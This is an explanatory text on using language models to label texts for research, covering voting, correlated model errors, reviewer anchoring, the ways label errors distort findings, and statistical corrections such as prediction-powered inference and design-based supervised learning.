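Suppose three models each label 80% of texts correctly on a yes-or-no task, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of texts, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such models, the majority would be right on 94.2%. Voting lowers accuracy if the models are usually wrong. For example, the majority of three models with 40% accuracy is right on only 35% of texts.

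Voting helps less when the models make the same errors. Suppose each model still mislabels 200 of 1,000 texts, but all three mislabel the same 100. If their other errors are unrelated, the majority is right on 869 texts, down from 896 when all errors are unrelated. If all 200 errors coincided, voting would be no more accurate than using one model.

Models share many errors, even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' public test results and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, so replacing weak models with better ones may reduce the benefit of combining models.

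Ding (2025) found a smaller overlap in errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models were wrong on 15 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as many as chance would produce. Some of the answer keys may have been wrong, which would make a correct shared answer look like a shared error.

In *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, Liu and Hou (2026) tested whether several cheap open models could replace an expensive closed one. They had 12 open-weight models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, label parts of research abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other.

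| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.464 |
| Majority vote | 0.781 |
| Best single open model, GLM-4 9B (2024) | 0.816 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.836 |
| Best weighted votes | 0.840 |

A plain majority vote did worse than the best open model because it counted all 12 models equally, although their accuracy ranged from 54% to 82%. Weighted votes did slightly better than GPT-4, but they appear to include the crowd workers' labels, so this result doesn't show that open models alone can match GPT-4. A second test in the same study used GPT-4's labels as the reference, so it measured agreement with GPT-4 instead of accuracy.

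Weighting makes sense when the annotators differ in accuracy. For a yes-or-no task with unrelated errors, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is the log odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.39 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.20 for one with 55%, so the better model should count as much as about seven of the weaker ones. Many methods estimate these weights without human labels, from how often each annotator agrees with the rest. That is risky with language models, because models that share a mistake will raise one another's weights. Measuring each model's accuracy on the validation sample avoids this.

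A project can have another model read the annotators' reasons and choose a label, instead of counting votes. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, built such a system with three model annotators and a verifier. The system learns from its mistakes on 200 labelled examples per task and was 4.5 points more accurate than the best alternative. The scoring was lenient, since a label counted as correct if two of five people had chosen it. All the annotators also ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1 for text, so the verifier is likely to share many of their blind spots.

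### Dividing the work between models and people

*CoAnnotating* was an early scheme for dividing the texts of a single dataset between people and a model. People labelled the texts on which GPT-3.5's answers varied most across the seven prompts, and GPT-3.5 labelled the rest. The researchers then trained a RoBERTa encoder on the combined labels. The table gives the encoder's macro F1, multiplied by 100, for two of the six tasks.

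| Share labelled by GPT-3.5 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, divided by variation | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| News topics, divided at random | 88.2 | 87.9 | 85.8 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| Stance on abortion, divided by variation | 60.2 | 58.2 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 53.6 |
| Stance on abortion, divided at random | 60.2 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 53.6 |

GPT-3.5 could label 40% of the news texts without lowering the encoder's score, but on stance any machine labelling lowered it. Differences of a few points are unreliable here. For example, on news topics, an encoder trained with a random 60% of machine labels scored worse than one trained with 100%, probably because of noise in training.

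Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, were more cautious and replaced at most one person's rating per item. They looked for the largest share of items on which GPT-4 could supply that rating without significantly changing agreement, starting with those on which its token probability was highest. This saved between 9% and 33% of the human work across ten tasks. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, cite that range and similarly use a model as a third annotator beside two people.

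Those percentages mostly reflect how many people rated each item. Replacing one of three ratings saves 33%, and replacing one of eleven saves 9%. On seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could supply one rating on every item, so selecting items by confidence made no difference. Selection mattered on the other three tasks, where GPT-4 could supply one rating on only 50% to 60% of items and the savings were 16.5%, 25% and 30%. A project that can afford only one human label per text would have to replace people entirely on some texts to make any saving. Ahmed and colleagues advise against this because, on most of their datasets, even GPT-4's most confident labels sometimes differed from the label most people chose.

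They also suggest checking how well different models agree before using any of them. Models tended to agree more with people on tasks where the models agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.65. Low agreement between models is a useful warning, as on one task about software warnings, where people agreed at an alpha of 0.80 and the models at only 0.12. High agreement is less reassuring, since models rating whether code summaries were concise agreed at 0.74 with each other but at only 0.21 with people, who also agreed poorly among themselves.

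Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, uses disagreement between models to decide what people read. The task was to extract names, addresses and consulting hours from scanned French medical directories. Two models read each page, and a person settled only the fields on which they differed. A second pair of models and another person did the same, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results. On a test page with 380 fields, the models' word error rates were 4% to 14%, and the final rate was 0.3%.

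On a larger set, each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of fields, up from 75% to 80% before the pages with the most disagreement were removed. The method also suits this task better than a yes-or-no category. Two models can misread a name in many ways, so their mistakes often differ, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

For a large collection, the number of texts people can review limits how much any of these schemes can improve accuracy. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the researcher reviews the 250 most doubtful and corrects the 125 that are wrong, accuracy rises from 90% to only 91.25%. Reading those texts may still be worthwhile, because they can reveal a missing codebook rule that affects many others.

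### Errors that no signal reveals

When every model confidently makes the same mistake, the wrong label looks like a correct one. For example, if the prompt omits the rule that foreign politics doesn't count as political, three models may all label a tweet about a French election "political" with 99% probability, however the question is worded. The same problem arises when all the models fall back on a default label.

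Shared errors also make a review scheme look more efficient than it is. The table covers the same three models with 80% accuracy, on the assumption that a person correctly labels every text on which they disagree.

| Out of 1,000 texts | Unrelated errors | 100 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Models differ, so a person reads the text | 480 | 267 |
| All three models are wrong, so nobody reads it | 8 | 101 |

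With shared errors, people have 213 fewer texts to read, but about 12 times as many mistakes remain.

One of Yi's two remaining errors arose this way. The directory split the surname "Taibout" over two lines, and both models in the first pair read the hyphen as an extra letter, giving "Taitbout". They agreed, so no person checked the field. In the second pair, one model made the same mistake and the other made a different one, and the person checking the field chose "Taitbout".

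To look for such errors, Yi had people check a random sample of 60 accepted fields. They found none, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. In the example with shared errors, 14% of the unanimous labels are wrong, so a sample of 60 would contain about eight errors. A researcher who draws such a sample should also record each text's chance of being selected, because later statistical corrections depend on it.

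### Reviewers who see the model's label first

Asking people to correct a model's label, which may seem faster, risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 themes. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B (2024), and others saw none.

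Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

The workers' majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they didn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would change a ranking of people's reasons for getting vaccinated.

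Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a person choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one, but the experiment had no expert labels against which to check them. It also used crowd workers on a subjective task, and trained annotators with a clear codebook might be harder to sway.

Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions can't provide a fair test of that model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, it rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Agreement between people also rises because they have all seen the same suggestion, so it no longer shows how clear the codebook is.

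People should therefore label the validation sample without seeing any model's answer. It is sensible to hide the answers for doubtful texts too, since annotators are often unsure about them. Yi argues that showing two conflicting answers reduces anchoring, but didn't test this, and for "Taibout" both answers were wrong. It is safer to record the person's own label first, then show the model's answer and ask them to reconsider only if the two differ.

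## What label errors do to research results

A political scientist wants to know whether one outlet tweets about politics more than another. The result depends on both how many tweets the model mislabels and which ones.

Suppose half of the 10,000 tweets come from a local newspaper and half from a business newspaper, and the model labels 90% of each paper's tweets correctly. The local paper often mentions mayors and school boards in passing, so 400 of the model's 500 errors on its tweets are wrong flags and 100 are misses. The business paper covers new laws in dry financial language, so 350 of the 500 errors on its tweets are misses and 150 are wrong flags. The table shows the effect of these errors in two cases.

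| | Local paper | Business paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: truly political | 25% | 25% | None |
| Case 1: labelled political | 31% | 21% | 10 points |
| Case 2: truly political | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Case 2: labelled political | 26% | 26% | None |

In case 1 the errors create a false difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 11.7 points. In case 2 the same errors hide a real difference. Labelling more tweets would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

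If the model has the same recall and specificity in both groups, it can't create a difference, but it shrinks any real one:

measured difference = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the error rates in the worked table, the multiplier is 0.65, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.5 points. Detecting it takes more than twice as many texts as it would with error-free labels.

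*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias results by an arbitrary amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. The bias is limited, however, when the result is a difference between two shares. Each share can be off by at most 5 points, so the difference can be off by at most 10. An error of that size matters little for a very common topic, but it can be larger than the real difference for a category that covers 5% of texts.

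Confidence intervals don't show when label errors have distorted a result. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Kotte adds that models err in different directions, so changing models halfway through a project can reverse its conclusion. If Zephyr had labelled the first year of that study's hate speech data and Mistral the second, the share of tweets labelled hateful would have risen from 43% to 75% with no change in the tweets.

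### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 models from 2024 and 2025 label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on each set of machine labels, and checked whether each machine-label result matched the human-label result in direction and in significance at the 5% level.

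| Labels from | Overall risk | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) | 32% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 33% | 27% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 35% | 30% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
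| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The strongest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Each figure is the average of two rates, the share of false effects among hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and the share of missed or reversed effects among those where they did. The two rates count equally, however many hypotheses there are of each kind.

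Random labels almost always hid a real effect but created a false one only 8% of the time. All the language models created false effects at least three times as often, which is good evidence that many of their errors are systematic. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

Current models would probably do better, since higher accuracy generally went with lower risk. But moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 percentage points, and Qwen 3 32B did worse than the older Qwen 2.5 of the same size. On one task, even a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50%.

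### What predicted the errors

Baumann and colleagues used another regression to look for predictors of wrong conclusions. Of the variation it explained, 56.6% was due to whether the analysis had found a significant difference and 10.2% to how far the p-value was from 0.05. They group these two factors as closeness to the significance threshold, which they call the strongest predictor, although only the second measures distance directly. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the machine labels led to a false effect almost 70% of the time.

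The regression explained only 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions, so most were hard to predict from the task, the F1 score or the choice of prompt. The task accounted for 20.8% of the explained variation, the F1 score for 7.7% and the choice of prompt for about 0.1%. The choice of prompt covers whether the prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief. Its share excludes any benefit from better accuracy, which the F1 score already captures.

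Changing the prompt can change an individual result even if prompts have a small effect on average. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. Researchers can nearly always get a significant result by trying enough combinations, so Baumann and colleagues ask them to register their models and prompts in advance and to report every combination they tried.

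The study found no significant link between the risk for a task and how well people agreed on it, but it could easily have missed one. The researchers had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed from most of the datasets, so all but five of the tasks with an agreement score had perfect agreement. The results do show that perfect agreement on the remaining texts doesn't make the machine labels safe to use.

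The "truth" in this study is a set of human labels, some from experts and some from crowd workers. Regressions on those labels also have sampling error, and labels from a second team of people would have moved some p-values across 0.05 too, so not all of the 31% is specific to language models. However, removing disputed texts probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

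### Estimating and removing the average error

A random sample of human labels makes it possible to correct the result without finding the individual errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this. For a single share, it takes the model's figure for the whole collection and subtracts the model's average error in the sample:

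estimate = flagged share in collection − (flagged share in sample − human share in sample)

Because the sample is random, the model flags the same share of it, on average, as of the whole collection. These two shares therefore cancel on average, leaving the human share. This holds however inaccurate the model is. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026).

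An estimate that is right on average can still vary a lot from sample to sample. Suppose the researcher has human labels for 500 random texts and machine labels for those and 10,000 others, with the worked table's error rates. Using the human labels alone, the variance of the estimated share is

0.05 × 0.95 / 500 = 0.000095

and the standard error is the square root of that, about 0.97 percentage points.

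For the corrected estimate, the first source of variation is the difference between the human and machine labels in the sample. That difference is 0 for 94% of texts, −1 for the 4.5% that the model wrongly flags and +1 for the 1.5% that it misses, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.03² = 0.0591. The second source is the flagged share among the 10,000 other texts, where the variance of a single label is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Together they give

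0.0591 / 500 + 0.0736 / 10,000 = 0.000126

or a standard error of about 1.12 points. The correction has made the estimate less precise than ignoring the model altogether.

### Why the plain correction can be worse than no model

With human labels alone, the estimate is uncertain because the number of members in the sample varies by chance, and only 5% of the texts are members. The plain correction makes the uncertainty depend mostly on how many of the model's errors are in the sample, and the model gets 6% of the texts wrong. When errors outnumber members, as they do here, the plain correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

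Song and colleagues show that, in general, the plain correction helps with a large collection only if the variance of the machine labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. In the worked table, the covariance is 0.035 − 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.031. The variance of the machine labels is 0.0736, which is more than twice the covariance (0.062), so the correction makes the estimate less precise.

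Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by applying only part of the correction. This is the weighted estimate used earlier for a rare category's prevalence. A weight λ of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With *n* human labels and *N* other texts, the best weight is

λ = covariance / ((1 + n/N) × variance of machine labels)

which here is 0.031 / (1.05 × 0.0736) = 0.40. The standard error falls to about 0.84 points.

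One way to express the gain is the effective number of human labels, meaning how many the researcher would need to reach the same precision without a model. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels (the Matthews correlation, for a yes-or-no category), it is

effective number = n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

When ρ is 0.52, the 500 labels are equivalent to about 680. The next table compares this result with that for a category that covers half of the texts, at the same recall and specificity.

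| Method | Standard error, 5% prevalence | Effective labels | Standard error, 50% prevalence | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.97 points | 500 | 2.24 points | 500 |
| Plain correction | 1.12 points | 380 | 1.84 points | 740 |
| Weighted correction | 0.84 points | 680 | 1.68 points | 880 |

Machine-labelling more texts hardly helps. Even with unlimited texts, the 500 labels at 5% prevalence would be worth only 690. A better model would help far more. With a correlation of 0.9, the same 500 labels would be worth about 2,200.

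The estimate loses some precision because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 100 labels, that threshold is 0.10, which most usable models will easily exceed.

### Correcting a comparison or a regression

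The researcher can draw 250 random tweets from each of the two newspapers and correct each paper's share separately. In case 1, the model's average error is +6 points for the local paper and −4 for the business paper. Subtracting these errors from the shares of 31% and 21% brings both back to 25%, apart from sampling error.

| Method | Estimated difference, on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
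| Machine labels, uncorrected | 10 points | ±1.7 points |
| Human labels alone | None | ±7.6 points |
| Weighted correction | None | ±5.2 points |

The model's average error over all 10,000 tweets is only 1 point, and subtracting it from both papers' shares would leave the false difference between them unchanged.

A regression with several explanatory variables needs something more general than separate samples for every group. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), gives each text a corrected value to use in place of its label:

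corrected value = prediction + (read / probability of being read) × (human label − prediction)

"Read" is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The prediction is the estimated probability that a person would answer "yes", given the machine label and anything else the researcher knows about the text, such as its outlet. The software uses cross-fitting to keep a text's own label from influencing its prediction. It predicts each group of texts with a model trained on the other groups, as in cross-validation.

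In the worked table, the prediction for a flagged text is the model's precision, 0.44. If people read 500 of 10,000 texts at random, each text has a 5% chance of being read. A flagged member that nobody reads gets 0.44, and one that somebody reads gets 0.44 + 20 × 0.56 = 11.64. That looks absurd for a yes-or-no label, but its average over repeated draws is

0.95 × 0.44 + 0.05 × 11.64 = 1

For a flagged non-member, the two possible values are 0.44 and −8.36, and the average is 0. Each text's corrected value therefore equals its human label on average, even if the predictions are poor. These values can replace the labels in linear and logistic regressions, which use the outcome only through sums over the texts. Standard regression software may reject an outcome of 11.64, which is one reason to use software written for the method.

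When estimating a single share from a simple random sample, DSL and the weighted correction give nearly the same answer. Here, the predictions for flagged and unflagged texts differ by 0.42, close to the weight of 0.40. DSL is more useful when other information predicts the label or when some texts are more likely to be read than others.

The basic version covers regressions in which the label is the outcome. Egami and colleagues note that it doesn't cover labels used as explanatory variables, and that it requires the whole collection to be available when sampling starts.

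### How the corrections performed in tests

Egami and colleagues (2023) estimated the prevalence of categories in 17 datasets, most with about 500 texts, using 100 human labels and the open model Flan-UL2. On misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points, and fewer than 1% of the confidence intervals contained the true share. When the estimate was corrected with design-based supervised learning (DSL), 96% did. The typical error with DSL was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, and matching it without the model would have taken about 135 human labels. On toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with DSL and 5.0 with the human labels alone, so the machine labels barely helped but did no harm.

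*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference on regressions from four datasets. The labels came from BERT (2018), DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 (both 2024), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Both methods came closer than the expert labels alone to the results that a full set of expert labels would give. DSL was better on average but less dependable, and on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone. The researchers couldn't explain why. They used at least 200 expert labels throughout because both methods became unstable below that.

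Baumann and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They tested 21 ways of using human labels, including DSL and confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people are more likely to read texts that the model has probably mislabelled. Using human labels where available and machine labels for the rest still gave false effects in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it considerably.

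The correction increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points over the uncorrected mixture. Much of that rise is unavoidable, because uncorrected machine labels give narrow intervals and many significant results, some of which happen to be real, while a valid interval from a few hundred human labels is much wider. If the two newspapers truly differed by 5 points, 500 human labels alone would detect the difference about 25% of the time, and the weighted correction would detect it about 46% of the time.

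More surprisingly, human labels alone did well. With 100 of them and no model, false effects occurred in about 10% of cases. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any correction. In large samples, prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight should do at least as well as human labels alone. The study's design may explain why it did not here. Baumann and colleagues turned their tasks into 250 yes-or-no questions, and many of those categories must have been rare. With few positive examples, the correction software sometimes failed and had to use other settings. They also counted only whether a result was significant in the right direction, whereas the other two studies measured how close the estimate was.

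All three studies are evidence against using machine labels without correction. The evidence that corrected estimates are better than estimates from human labels alone is good when the category is fairly common and there are at least 200 human labels, but weak with fewer labels. A researcher can report the human-only estimate next to the corrected one, since it needs no further labelling. If the two differ by much more than their margins of error allow, something has probably gone wrong with the sampling or the software.

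### Why the sample needs known probabilities

The corrections work only if the researcher knows each text's chance of being in the human sample, but that chance can vary from text to text. In a collection of 10,000 texts with the worked table's error rates, the model flags 800. If people read 125 of those and 375 of the other 9,200, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, which is as good as about 950 human labels on randomly chosen texts. The gain comes from reading a larger share of the texts whose labels are most uncertain.

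The calculation has to weight each sampled text by the number of texts it represents, as with the split sample for measuring recall. Without weights, the average error would be estimated at nearly 13 percentage points instead of 3, and subtracting it from the flagged share of 8% would give a negative prevalence.

Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the human-labelled texts in a validation sample across categories, which is sensible for measuring performance in each one. A balanced sample can also be used to correct results for label errors, but only if the researcher recorded how it was drawn. Texts that someone picked because they looked interesting can't be used for this, because their probability of selection is unknown.

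Every text also needs some chance of being read by a person, even if several models agree on its label. If people never read the texts on which models agree, weighting cannot correct for the mistakes the models share. The chance can be small for these texts, but each one that is read then gets a large weight, which makes the estimate less precise.

### Keeping the sample apart from prompt development

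Suppose the researcher revises the prompt while looking at the errors in the 500 human-labelled texts. Wrong flags fall from 4.5% to 2.5% in the sample, but only to 3.5% in the rest of the collection, because some of the new rules fit only the sampled texts. Misses stay at 1.5%. The model therefore overestimates prevalence by 1 percentage point in the sample and by 2 points elsewhere. The plain correction subtracts only 1 point, which gives a prevalence of 6% instead of 5%.

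Song and colleagues call it double-dipping when the same data are used to train a model and to correct it. In their example with house prices, this produced intervals so narrow that they missed the true value too often. Using the correction sample to choose the best of 20 prompts causes a milder form of the same problem.

The simplest solution is to set some labels aside for prompt development. In the worked example, setting aside 100 and using the other 400 for the correction gives a standard error of about 0.93 points, only slightly better than the 0.97 from using all 500 human labels without a model. For a rare category, setting labels aside is therefore worthwhile only if prompt development noticeably improves the model.

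When training is automated, as in fine-tuning, the researcher can cross-fit the model instead of setting labels aside. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found cross-fitting consistently more powerful. Cross-fitting doesn't work when a person revises the prompts, because the person can't forget the texts between rounds.

### When the human labels contain errors

Correcting a result with human labels moves it towards what the human annotators would have said, including their mistakes. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated collections of 50,000 items in which two coders labelled a tenth of the items and made some of the same errors on hard ones. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, and when they used the coders' combined labels for the correction, none of the 95% intervals for the regression coefficient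 contained the true value. The estimated prevalence was nearly right because the coders missed about as many items as they wrongly flagged, so checking the total would not have revealed the problem.

An expert had also judged between a tenth and a quarter of the items the coders labelled. Using only those items restored valid intervals but left the coders' other labels unused. Chew and Williams therefore apply the correction twice, using the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels and the result to correct the machine labels. This lowered the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, except when the coders were so unreliable that their labels added almost nothing.

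This method still treats the expert's judgement as the truth. It suits categories where a careful reading of the codebook settles the label, but texts that remain ambiguous need a range instead. A small project can use the same design. With 500 texts to label, one person can label them all and a second, more experienced person can relabel a random 100 without seeing the first labels.
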